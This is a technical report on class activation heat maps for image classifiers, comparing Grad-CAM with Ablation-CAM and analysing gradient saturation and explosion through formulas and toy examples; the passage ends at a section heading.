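# Ablation-CAM and the problem of gradient saturation in heat maps

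## Feature maps, class scores and gradient-based heat maps

Ablation-CAM explains the decisions of an image classifier. Given a photograph and a class, such as "tiger cat", it produces a heat map, an overlay that is bright where the photograph supplied evidence for the class and dark elsewhere. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) proposed it in response to criticism of gradient-based methods such as the widely used Grad-CAM. A gradient can be close to zero for a part of the network on which the decision depends, a problem called gradient saturation. Ablation-CAM instead switches such parts off and measures the effect on the output.

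Both methods start from the feature maps inside a convolutional neural network and build on an older method, class activation mapping (CAM).

### From an image to feature maps

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each of them a small block of weights learned in training. The network slides a filter across the grid, and at every position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. It then usually applies ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which replaces negative results with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, give the calculation in a form that amounts to

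$$A^k_{ij} = \max(v_k \cdot x_{ij},\, 0),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the patch of the input centred at position $(i,j)$ and $v_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$. The grid of results from one filter is a feature map. Each position in it is a cell, and the number in the cell is an activation. A high activation means that the patch resembles the pattern to which the filter responds. Later layers take the feature maps of earlier layers as their input, so their filters respond to larger and more complex patterns: edges and colours at first, parts of objects towards the end.

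The rest of this report uses two networks as examples. Both sort photographs into the 1000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers with 3×3 filters. Its input is an image of 224×224 pixels. Pooling layers halve the width and height by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block, while the number of filters per layer grows from 64 to 512. Four of the five pooling layers come before the last convolutional layer, which therefore produces 512 feature maps of 14×14 cells.

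ResNet-50 is deeper, and its last convolutional layer produces 2048 feature maps of 7×7 cells. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, made networks this deep trainable by adding the input of each small block of layers to its output.

### From feature maps to class scores

The layers between the chosen feature maps and the output are called the head. The two networks have different heads, and this difference affects almost everything that follows.

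In VGG-16, a fifth pooling layer shrinks the 512 maps to 7×7 cells. The network then flattens all 25,088 activations into one list and passes it through two hidden layers of 4096 units each, both with ReLU, and a final layer with one output per class. These three layers hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million weights. The head is nonlinear because a hidden unit outputs zero until its total input is positive, so one feature map's contribution to the result depends on the activations in the other maps.

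Lin and colleagues objected that layers of this kind act as a "black box" between the feature maps and the classes. They replaced them with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to the average of its activations. In their own network the last layer had exactly one map per class, and the averages went straight to the output. ResNet-50 also averages its maps, but then combines the 2048 averages in a single layer of weights. Its head is linear:

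$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right) + b^c.$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $w^c_k$ is the weight that connects map $k$ to that class, $Z$ is the number of cells in a map (49 in ResNet-50) and $b^c$ is a constant. The amount each map adds to the score does not depend on the other maps.

The class score, which many papers call the logit, is the network's output for a class before the last step. It can be any number, positive or negative. The last step in both networks is softmax, which turns the scores of all classes into class probabilities that add up to 1:

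$$p^c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_d \exp(y^d)}.$$

Many papers call this probability the network's confidence. It is easily confused with the class score, but the two can behave quite differently. Take three classes with scores of 4, 2 and 1. The first class has a probability of 0.84. If the second score rises to 4, the probability of the first class falls to 0.49, although its own score has not changed. A feature map that is evidence only for a rival class can therefore change a class's probability without changing its score. Explaining the score is a different task from explaining the probability, and a method has to be designed for one or the other.

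### The common form of the heat map

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on heat maps of the CAM type and gave their common form as a weighted sum of feature maps, usually followed by ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right).$$

The number $\alpha^c_k$ is the map weight. It multiplies every activation in feature map $k$, and the method adds the weighted maps together cell by cell. Papers vary in which layer they take the maps from and in how they test the result, but what chiefly separates one method of this form from another is how it arrives at the map weights. CAM, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM can take the same 512 maps from VGG-16, or the same 2048 from ResNet-50, and disagree only about how much each should count. (For VGG-16, as it turns out, CAM has no answer at all.)

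The feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, so their activations are never negative. The sign of a map's weight alone therefore determines whether the map adds to or subtracts from the heat map for the class. The ReLU in the formula then sets to zero every cell where the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones.

Most users take the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) expected this layer to offer the best compromise because its filters respond to meaningful parts of objects and its maps still record where those parts are, which fully connected layers do not. When they tried earlier layers, the heat maps became progressively worse at locating the object.

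The resulting grid is small, so software enlarges it to the size of the image before display, commonly by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels by blending neighbouring cells. The software also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, typically by subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the range.

Both steps affect what a reader may conclude from the picture. Enlargement stretches each cell of a 14×14 map over a patch of about 16×16 pixels, but the activation in that cell depends on a much larger area. Counting through the layers of VGG-16 gives a square 196 pixels wide, which is most of the image. A sharp-looking boundary in the heat map is mostly a product of the interpolation. Rescaling discards the absolute size of the evidence, so a class with almost no evidence gets a heat map just as bright as a class with strong evidence. Rescaling also means that only the proportions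 between the map weights matter, since multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the final picture unchanged.

### CAM: weights from a linear head

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that a linear head already contains a set of map weights. The weight $w^c_k$ states how much the average of map $k$ contributes to class $c$, so they used it directly: $\alpha^c_k = w^c_k$. The justification is a change in the order of two sums. Leaving out the constant $b^c$ (which they set to zero in their own networks), the class score is

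$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \right).$$

The expression in brackets is the value of the heat map at cell $(i,j)$ before any ReLU or rescaling, and the class score is the average of those values over all the cells. (The CAM paper defines the pooled value as a sum rather than an average, which changes only a constant factor.) Given the last feature maps, CAM therefore divides the score exactly among the cells of the grid, which most heat maps cannot do.

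CAM only works on networks with a linear head. In VGG-16, no single weight connects a feature map to a class, so CAM has no weights to use for its heat map. Each activation feeds into 4096 hidden units through 4096 separate weights, some positive and some negative, and then passes through a second hidden layer before it reaches the class scores.

Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by rebuilding the network. In networks from the VGG-16 family, they replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with a new convolutional layer of 1024 filters, global average pooling and a linear output layer, then trained the result further on the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. The share of validation images with a wrong top prediction rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two more convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%.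 Even when accuracy drops only slightly, the heat map explains the rebuilt network's decision rather than the original network's.

### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted map weights for any head, without rebuilding or retraining, and they took them from the gradient.

A gradient is a collection of slopes. Suppose that the activation in some cell is 4 and the class score is 10. If raising the activation slightly, to 4.01, and rerunning the head gives a score of 10.004, the score has risen by 0.4 times the change in the activation. This ratio, 0.4, is the slope of the score with respect to that cell, written $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the slopes for every cell of every map in one backward pass from the class score through the head, so the cells don't have to be changed one at a time.

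Grad-CAM averages these slopes over the cells of a feature map and uses the average as the map weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The remaining steps follow the common form: multiply, add, apply ReLU, enlarge and rescale. Selvaraju and colleagues use the gradient of the class score before softmax, not of the class probability. In principle, any output with a gradient can replace the class score, and they applied the method to networks for image captioning and visual question answering.

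In a made-up example with two feature maps of 2×2 cells, the slopes average 0.2 for map 1 and −0.1 for map 2. These averages are the map weights.

| Cell | Map 1: activation | Map 1: slope | Map 2: activation | Map 2: slope | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
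| Bottom right | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom left cell, for instance, the weighted sum is 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The heat map is brightest at the top left, where map 1 is strongly active, and faint at the bottom left, where map 2 cancels half of map 1's contribution. The highest activation is in the bottom right cell of map 2, but map 2 has a negative weight for this class, so ReLU sets that cell of the heat map to zero. Grad-CAM averages the slopes over each map and gives all its cells the same weight, so the top left cell of map 1 gets a weight of 0.2 even though its slope is 0.4.

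Selvaraju and colleagues tested some of these choices by drawing a box around the brightest region of each heat map and counting an image as an error if the box or the predicted label was wrong. On ImageNet's validation images, the error rate was 59.65% with the final ReLU and 74.98% without it, which fits their explanation that negative cells tend to belong to other classes in the picture. Taking the largest slope in each map instead of the average barely changed the error rate (59.96%).

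For a linear head, Grad-CAM gives the same weights as CAM up to a constant. Raising one cell by a small amount raises the map's average by $1/Z$ times that amount, and the score by $w^c_k / Z$ times it. This slope is the same for every cell in the map, so the Grad-CAM weight is $w^c_k / Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues call the two weights equal in their main text and include the constant $1/Z$ in an appendix, noting that it disappears when the heat map is normalised for display. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM therefore shows the same picture as CAM with its negative cells set to zero, and the map weights for a given class are the same for every photograph.

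A nonlinear head has no weights that link feature maps directly to class scores, so the gradient serves as a less reliable substitute. Eshghi and colleagues note that gradients measure local sensitivity, which need not match what a feature contributed. A gradient describes how the score responds to a tiny change in an activation, whereas a feature map's importance is more naturally measured by what the score would be without it. In VGG-16 the gradients also change from one photograph to the next, because each photograph activates a different set of hidden units, and a hidden unit whose output is zero passes no gradient back to the feature maps.

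## Gradient saturation and how it hides important feature maps

An activation can matter a great deal to the output of a network and still have a slope of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small example, a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, so does the output. At $x = 1$ the ReLU switches off, and the output stays at 1 for all larger $x$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so a method that measured importance by the gradient would give $x$ no importance there, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

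Gradient saturation occurs when the gradient with respect to an input or a feature map is near zero, although removing that input or map would change the output. A zero gradient alone does not show saturation. A network that ignores $x$ and always outputs 1 has the same zero slope at $x = 2$ as a network that is saturated there, but its gradient correctly gives $x$ no importance. Telling the two networks apart requires checking the output at another point, such as $x = 0$.

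Sundararajan and colleagues turned this into a requirement called sensitivity. It is defined relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. If an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the network gives different outputs for the two, an explanation method must assign that feature some importance. Gradients fail this requirement. As a remedy, the same paper proposes integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input.

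An image classifier can saturate in two places. Output saturation occurs in the final sigmoid or softmax when the class probability is close to 1, while internal saturation occurs in nonlinear units inside the head. The two have very different effects on a Grad-CAM heat map, though papers often mention them together.

### Output saturation and the Pascal VOC photographs

Desai and Ramaswamy illustrated the problem on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. Many of these photographs contain more than one kind. Their network therefore ends in a separate sigmoid for each class instead of a softmax, and the class probabilities need not add up to 1. The sigmoid and its slope are

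$$p^c = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-y^c)}, \qquad \frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^c} = p^c (1 - p^c).$$

The slope is largest at a class score of 0 and shrinks quickly as the probability approaches 1:

| Class score | Class probability | Slope of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

At a score of 10, a small change in any feature map has almost no effect on the probability, even if the score depends heavily on that map.

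Desai and Ramaswamy demonstrate the problem on a VGG-16 that they fine-tuned on Pascal VOC. They show photographs with two kinds of object for which the network is practically certain of a class, with labels such as "Person: 1.0", and the Grad-CAM maps for that class also highlight the other object. Their supplement adds five more photographs with saturated outputs. Four contain two classes (a person and a bottle, a person and a dining table, a horse and a person, a bicycle and a person), and they write that Grad-CAM highlights regions of the other class in these as well. The fifth shows a sheep, and they describe its map as generally poorer in quality. They attribute both faults to saturation.

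The supplement has no Pascal VOC photographs with unsaturated outputs to compare with these five, so we can't tell from the examples alone whether they show an effect of saturation or just how Grad-CAM behaves on any picture with two objects.

### Why a saturated sigmoid does not alter the heat map

There is also a difficulty with the explanation itself, which follows from Grad-CAM's formula. Suppose that someone computes Grad-CAM from the sigmoid output instead of the class score. By the chain rule, the slope for each cell is the slope of the sigmoid times the slope of the class score:

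$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p^c(1-p^c)\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The factor $p^c(1-p^c)$ depends only on the class score, so it is the same for every cell of every feature map. Averaging over the cells gives map weights of $p^c(1-p^c)\,\alpha^c_k$. All the weights shrink in the same proportion, so the rescaled heat map stays the same.

In the earlier example, the map weights were 0.2 and −0.1, and the heat map had a value of 0.8 at the top left and 0.2 at the bottom left. Adding a sigmoid at a score of 10 shrinks the weights to 0.000009 and −0.0000045, and the two cells to 0.000036 and 0.000009. After rescaling, the cells are 1 and 0.25, the same as without the sigmoid.

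This is a deduction from the definitions, not an experimental finding. One could check it directly by computing the maps for the same Pascal VOC photographs from both the sigmoid output and the class score. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) states the underlying principle for a related formula, remarking that one can ignore a global constant factor because software normalises the heat map anyway. The paper still lists a nearly saturated output as a limitation of Grad-CAM and does not apply the remark to it.

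A small experiment by Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, also fits the argument. They computed Grad-CAM maps for VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, from the softmax probability and from its logarithm. The gradients of these two outputs differ only by the positive factor $1/p^c$, and in the example they show, the maps look almost the same. The test is weak because $1/p^c$ is close to 1 for a confident prediction, so the gradients themselves hardly differ.

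Output saturation can still do damage in one way, through rounding. In the 32-bit format that most networks use, the largest number below 1 is about 0.00000006 less than 1, so once the class score exceeds roughly 17, the computer rounds the sigmoid's output to exactly 1. Software that calculates the slope as $p^c(1-p^c)$ then gets zero, which makes every map weight zero and the heat map blank. It is hard to see how this could produce a map that spreads from a person onto a bottle. At slightly lower scores the computed slope is inaccurate, but the same inaccurate number multiplies every weight, so it cancels too.

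If the software prints one decimal place, any score above about 2.9 gets the label "Person: 1.0", so you can't tell from the label how high the score was.

So something else must explain the spilled heat maps. One possibility is internal saturation in VGG-16's nonlinear head, which can affect some feature maps but not others. Another is that Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so a map that is active on both the person and the bottle highlights both, even without saturation.

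Desai and Ramaswamy caution about using normalised outputs, meaning outputs after the sigmoid or softmax. Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM on the class score, where output saturation can't occur, but Lerma and Lucas found that some implementations take the gradient of the softmax probability instead.

### Softmax subtracts the evidence for other classes

With softmax the calculation has an extra term, because a class probability depends on the scores of all the classes. Its slopes are

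$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^c} = p^c(1-p^c), \qquad \frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^d} = -p^c p^d \quad \text{for } d \neq c.$$

The slope for the class's own score is the same as for the sigmoid. Raising a rival's score lowers the probability, and more so the more probable the rival already is. A feature map acts on the probability through every class score at once, so its map weight is the sum of all these effects. Writing $\tilde{\alpha}^c_k$ for the weight computed from the probability and $\alpha^d_k$ for the weight computed from the score of class $d$, this gives

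$$\tilde{\alpha}^c_k = p^c(1-p^c)\left( \alpha^c_k - \sum_{d \neq c} \frac{p^d}{1-p^c}\, \alpha^d_k \right).$$

The factor in front is again common to all the maps and cancels. The term in brackets is the map's weight for class $c$ minus its average weight for the other classes, with each class counted in proportion to its share of the remaining probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent statement for whole heat maps. Before ReLU, the Grad-CAM heat map computed from the probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the heat map for class $c$ and the heat map for each other class.

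The earlier example of three classes with scores of 4, 2 and 1 shows what the subtraction can do. The first class has a probability of 0.84, and the other two share the remaining 0.16 in the proportion 0.73 to 0.27. Suppose that a feature map has weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 for the three class scores. For the first class, the expression in brackets is

$$0.3 - (0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.1) \approx -0.09.$$

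The feature map raises the first class's score but raises the second class's score more. On balance, it lowers the first class's probability, so its sign in the heat map flips.

None of this depends on saturation. If the first score were 14 instead of 4 and the weights stayed the same, the probability would be 0.99999 and the common factor would fall from 0.13 to 0.000008. The other classes would still split the remaining probability in the same proportions, so the expression in brackets would still be −0.09. A heat map computed from a softmax probability can differ a lot from one computed from the class score because it shows what supports this class over the others.

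The subtraction also tends to keep a map from spreading onto other objects. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives an example in which Grad-CAM no longer highlights a boxer dog when computed from the softmax probability. If normalising the output caused the spreading, we would expect the opposite. Separate sigmoids involve no such subtraction, so a person map from the Pascal VOC network lacks this protection against spreading onto the bottle.

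Researchers disagree about whether to compute gradients from the class scores or from the softmax probabilities. Lerma and Lucas point out that adding the same quantity to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that quantity varies with the activations, however, it changes the gradients of the scores. Two networks that always produce the same probabilities can therefore have different score-based heat maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered classifier and a photograph of a soccer ball. The alteration strongly distorts the Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores but does not change those computed from the probabilities.

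Lerma and Lucas still suggest using class scores for Grad-CAM because they consider Grad-CAM prone to vanishing gradients. If the common factor cancels, this reason is much weaker. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) provides some experimental support for the opposite choice. It tests explanations on networks with a planted trigger, so the tester knows which part of the image caused the prediction. In these tests, CAM-type methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities rather than class scores.

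### Internal saturation

Saturation inside the head is harder to dismiss, because the factor that shrinks the gradient need not be the same for every feature map. A toy network with two feature maps is enough to show it. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the averages of the maps

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let the class score be

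$$y = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_1) + m_2.$$

The head contains one hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_1)$, which in effect detects that the evidence in map 1 is missing. It is active when $m_1$ is below 1, and it then lowers the score by up to 2 points. Here $m_1$ is 2 and $m_2$ is 0.5. The hidden unit receives $1 - 2 = -1$ and outputs zero, so the score is $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$.

Grad-CAM needs the slopes. Raising or lowering any cell of map 1 slightly leaves the hidden unit at zero and the score at 2.5, so all four slopes for map 1 are zero. Raising a cell of map 2 by a small amount raises $m_2$, and with it the score, by a quarter of that amount. The map weights are therefore 0 and 0.25, and the heat map is

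$$0 \times A^1 + 0.25 \times A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which rescaling turns into a single bright cell in the bottom right corner. The top row is dark, although setting map 1 to zero would lower the score from 2.5 to 0.5. Grad-CAM shows only the evidence that accounts for the last half point.

Rescaling can't repair this map, since zero times any factor is still zero. Using the class score instead of a probability doesn't help either, because the score itself is flat. If the toy network ended in a sigmoid, the probability would be 0.92 and the sigmoid's slope would be 0.07. The map weights would fall to 0 and 0.018, and the heat map would look the same.

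Internal saturation also has an odd consequence. The stronger the evidence in map 1, the less of it Grad-CAM may show:

| Top-row activations in map 1 | $m_1$ | Class score | Weight of map 1 | Weight of map 2 | Top row of heat map, rescaled | Bottom right cell, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

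Between the first line and the second, the activations in the top row rise from 1.8 to 2.2 and the score rises too, but the top row goes from the brightest part of the heat map to black. On a photograph, this would look as if the network had stopped using that part of the object.

The head can go flat when a hidden unit switches off, but also while all its hidden units are active. For $m_1 \ge 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 - 1)$ gives the same curve as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_1)$, rising to 1 and staying there. Above 1, both hidden units in the first formula are active, but their slopes of +1 and −1 cancel. So checking that enough of VGG-16's 8192 hidden units are active doesn't rule out saturation.

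Saturation can't hide a feature map in a linear head such as ResNet-50's, because the slopes are fixed, so a zero slope means the score doesn't depend on the map. Saturation can still arise in ResNet-50 if someone applies Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, because the layers above it then contain ReLUs. Lucas and colleagues note more generally that the problem can affect any layer, even for someone who avoids the softmax.

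### Explosion: a steep slope and a small effect

The opposite error occurs when the score is locally steep in a feature map that contributes little overall. Desai and Ramaswamy call this explosion. (In work on training, "exploding gradients" usually means something else, namely gradients that grow from layer to layer until learning becomes unstable.) Suppose that a feature map with an average of $m$ contributes

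$$10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 0.95)$$

to the class score. At $m = 1$ the contribution is only 0.5, and removing the map would cost the score half a point. The slope with respect to $m$, however, is 10. Anyone who took that slope at face value and extended it back to $m = 0$ would expect the removal to cost 10 points, twenty times the true figure.

Now let a second map, also with an average of 1, contribute $2m$. It adds 2 points to the score, four times as much as the first map, but its slope is only 2, so Grad-CAM gives the first map five times the weight of the second. If the two maps are active in different places, the heat map is brightest in the region that contributes less to the score.

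The weight is also unstable. If the average of the first map fell from 1 to 0.94, its contribution would fall from 0.5 to zero. The score would change only modestly, but the map's weight would drop from the largest in the network to zero. Like internal saturation, explosion distorts the heat map only because it affects some maps and not others. If every slope were ten times too steep, rescaling would remove the excess.

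### How much of this happens in trained networks

Toy functions show that a failure is possible, but not that it occurs in networks trained on photographs. Desai and Ramaswamy cite two well-known critical papers when they discuss saturation, but neither paper lists saturation as the cause of the problems it describes.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They compared heat maps before and after replacing the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A method whose maps stay the same in these tests can't be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM.

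"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mentions saturation only when describing two other methods that can address it: integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input. The maps from both methods still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, so a viewer could easily have taken them for valid explanations. Grad-CAM passed this randomisation test, but the test checks for a different fault and does not rule out saturation, since a saturated gradient would also change when the weights do.

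The second paper, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017), does not discuss saturation. Kindermans and colleagues built two networks for recognising handwritten digits, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and one for the same images shifted to run from −1 to 0. They adjusted the constants in the second network's first layer to make up for the shift, so both networks give the same output for every digit. A reliable method should therefore explain both in the same way. Plain gradients did, the product of gradient and input did not, and integrated gradients did only with a suitable baseline. With a carefully chosen shift, they also made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. If anything, these results favour the gradient over some of the methods designed to improve on it.

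The best direct evidence of saturation in a large image classifier comes from *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan tested GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network trained on ImageNet, on 30 randomly chosen photographs. They brightened each photograph in steps from black to its full brightness and recorded the output for the class that scored highest at full brightness. The softmax probability levelled off for all 30 photographs, for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness, even where the final probability was well below 1. The class score before softmax and the activations in intermediate layers also levelled off, so saturation in this network doesn't come from the softmax alone.

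The Ablation-CAM paper suggests that saturation is a by-product of successful training. Early in training, the gradients for important features are large. Once the network has learned those features well, a typical photograph lies far from the point where the decision would change, and the gradients there are small. If so, a good classifier would be more prone to saturation than a poor one.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the effect on a heat map. GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, but the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. This looks more like explosion than saturation, because the gradients were comparatively large at pixels whose removal did not lower the probability.

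The brightness experiment is limited evidence about Grad-CAM. It changes all the pixels together, so a flat curve means only that their combined effect is near zero. Individual slopes can still be large if positive and negative ones cancel out. For the camera image, Sundararajan and colleagues also plotted the average size of the pixel gradients, which was close to zero at full brightness. But these were gradients of the softmax probability, and saturation of the softmax output would also make them small.

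GoogLeNet has a linear head, so the gradient of its class score with respect to the last feature maps can't saturate. The levelling-off measured in that score must therefore arise between the pixels and those maps, whereas Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer uses only the gradient of the score with respect to the maps.

Saturation is nonetheless still a standard explanation for poor gradient-based maps. In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) attribute incomplete coverage of objects partly to saturation from "sigmoid or ReLU", but they cite earlier work for this instead of measuring it. Their main results are for ResNet-50, where the same objection applies to the last convolutional layer. VGG-16 is a better place to look because its head is nonlinear. Testing whether that head hides important maps requires comparing each map's gradient with the network's score when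 that map is removed.

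## Ablation-CAM: weighting a feature map by what its removal costs

Researchers were using ablation, which means switching off parts of a trained network to find out what they do, before anyone used it to make heat maps. In a convolutional network, it usually means replacing all the activations of a feature map with a fixed value, in most cases zero, and running the remaining layers as before. Two studies from 2018 used ablation to test how much a single feature map matters, and their results seem at first to conflict.

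### Ablation before heat maps

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a network depends most on the feature maps that respond mainly to one class. They measured a map's selectivity by taking its average activation for the class that activates it most, subtracting its average for all the other classes, and dividing the difference by the sum of the two averages. A map with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The measure is 0 for a map that responds equally to every class and 1 for a map that responds to only one.

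They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They set whole feature maps to zero in the two convolutional networks, and single hidden units to zero in the digit network, which has no feature maps. They recorded how much this changed the loss on test images, where the loss is the error measure that training minimises.

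Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Its correlation with the damage from ablation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing the more selective maps tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In ResNet-50, removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may give a misleading picture of how a network works.

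This would be awkward for a heat map meant to explain one class, but the damage in these tests is an average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed how much such an average can hide in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed one filter at a time by setting its weights and its constant to zero, and measured accuracy on validation images both overall and for each class.

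One filter in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall figure barely moved because a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points.

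Removing any single filter from the convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Yet for more than half of the filters in the last of these layers, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Selectivity predicted the largest loss in any one class but not the overall loss, so the two studies are compatible. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar mixture, with some units important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

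The 2018 study also gives some reason to think that individual feature maps are meaningful units to remove. Zhou and colleagues mixed a layer's maps by a random rotation, which they could undo exactly, and removed one mixture at a time. The largest class losses were smaller than when they removed real maps. However, the damage from removing one map depends on how the network was trained. When they used dropout, switching off a random half of the last layer's maps at each training step, the network spread its information about each class over many maps, and removing any one of them did much less damage.

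Both studies average over many photographs, whereas a heat map has to explain one. Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If a removal lowers the winning class's score from 12 to 9 and the next class has a score of 7, the prediction is still right and accuracy does not change. Ablation-CAM applies the same operation to a single photograph and records the change in one class's score.

### The algorithm

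The method of Desai and Ramaswamy needs a trained network, a photograph, a class to explain and a choice of convolutional layer, normally the last. In pseudocode:

```
run the whole network on the photograph
store the feature maps A[1], ..., A[K] and the class score y

for k = 1 to K:
    copy the stored maps and set every activation of map k to zero
    run the head on the copy and record the class score y_k
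    weight[k] = (y - y_k) / y

heat map = ReLU(weight[1]*A[1] + ... + weight[K]*A[K])
enlarge the heat map to the size of the photograph and rescale it
```

Each ablation starts again from the full set of stored maps, so only one map is missing at any time. Written with the class $c$, the weight and the heat map are

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_k}{y^c}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right).$$

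The weight is the ablation drop divided by the original score. If removing a map lowers the score from 12 to 9, its weight is 0.25. The weight is 0 if removing the map doesn't change the score, and negative if removing it raises the score.

Dividing by the score doesn't change the finished heat map as long as the score is positive, because it divides every weight by the same number and rescaling cancels any common factor. The shares need not add up to 1. In a nonlinear head, how much the score drops when one map is removed depends on the maps that remain, and even a linear head has a constant term that removing maps doesn't change.

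Zero is one natural value for an absent feature map, since ReLU outputs zero wherever the input doesn't match a filter's pattern. The algorithm doesn't use gradients, so it would also work on a head that has no usable gradient, such as one with units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The output doesn't have to be a class, either. In their supplement, Desai and Ramaswamy apply the method to a captioning network trained on Flickr30K. For a photograph captioned "Dog is running across the beach", they make one heat map for "dog" and another for "beach". They judge these maps much easier to interpret than Grad-CAM's, but they show only this one photograph.

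A variant called Guided Ablation-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged heat map pixel by pixel with the output of guided backpropagation, as Selvaraju and colleagues had done with Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM was designed to avoid gradients, but this variant uses them again. Its fine detail also comes from guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

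### The toy network with each map removed

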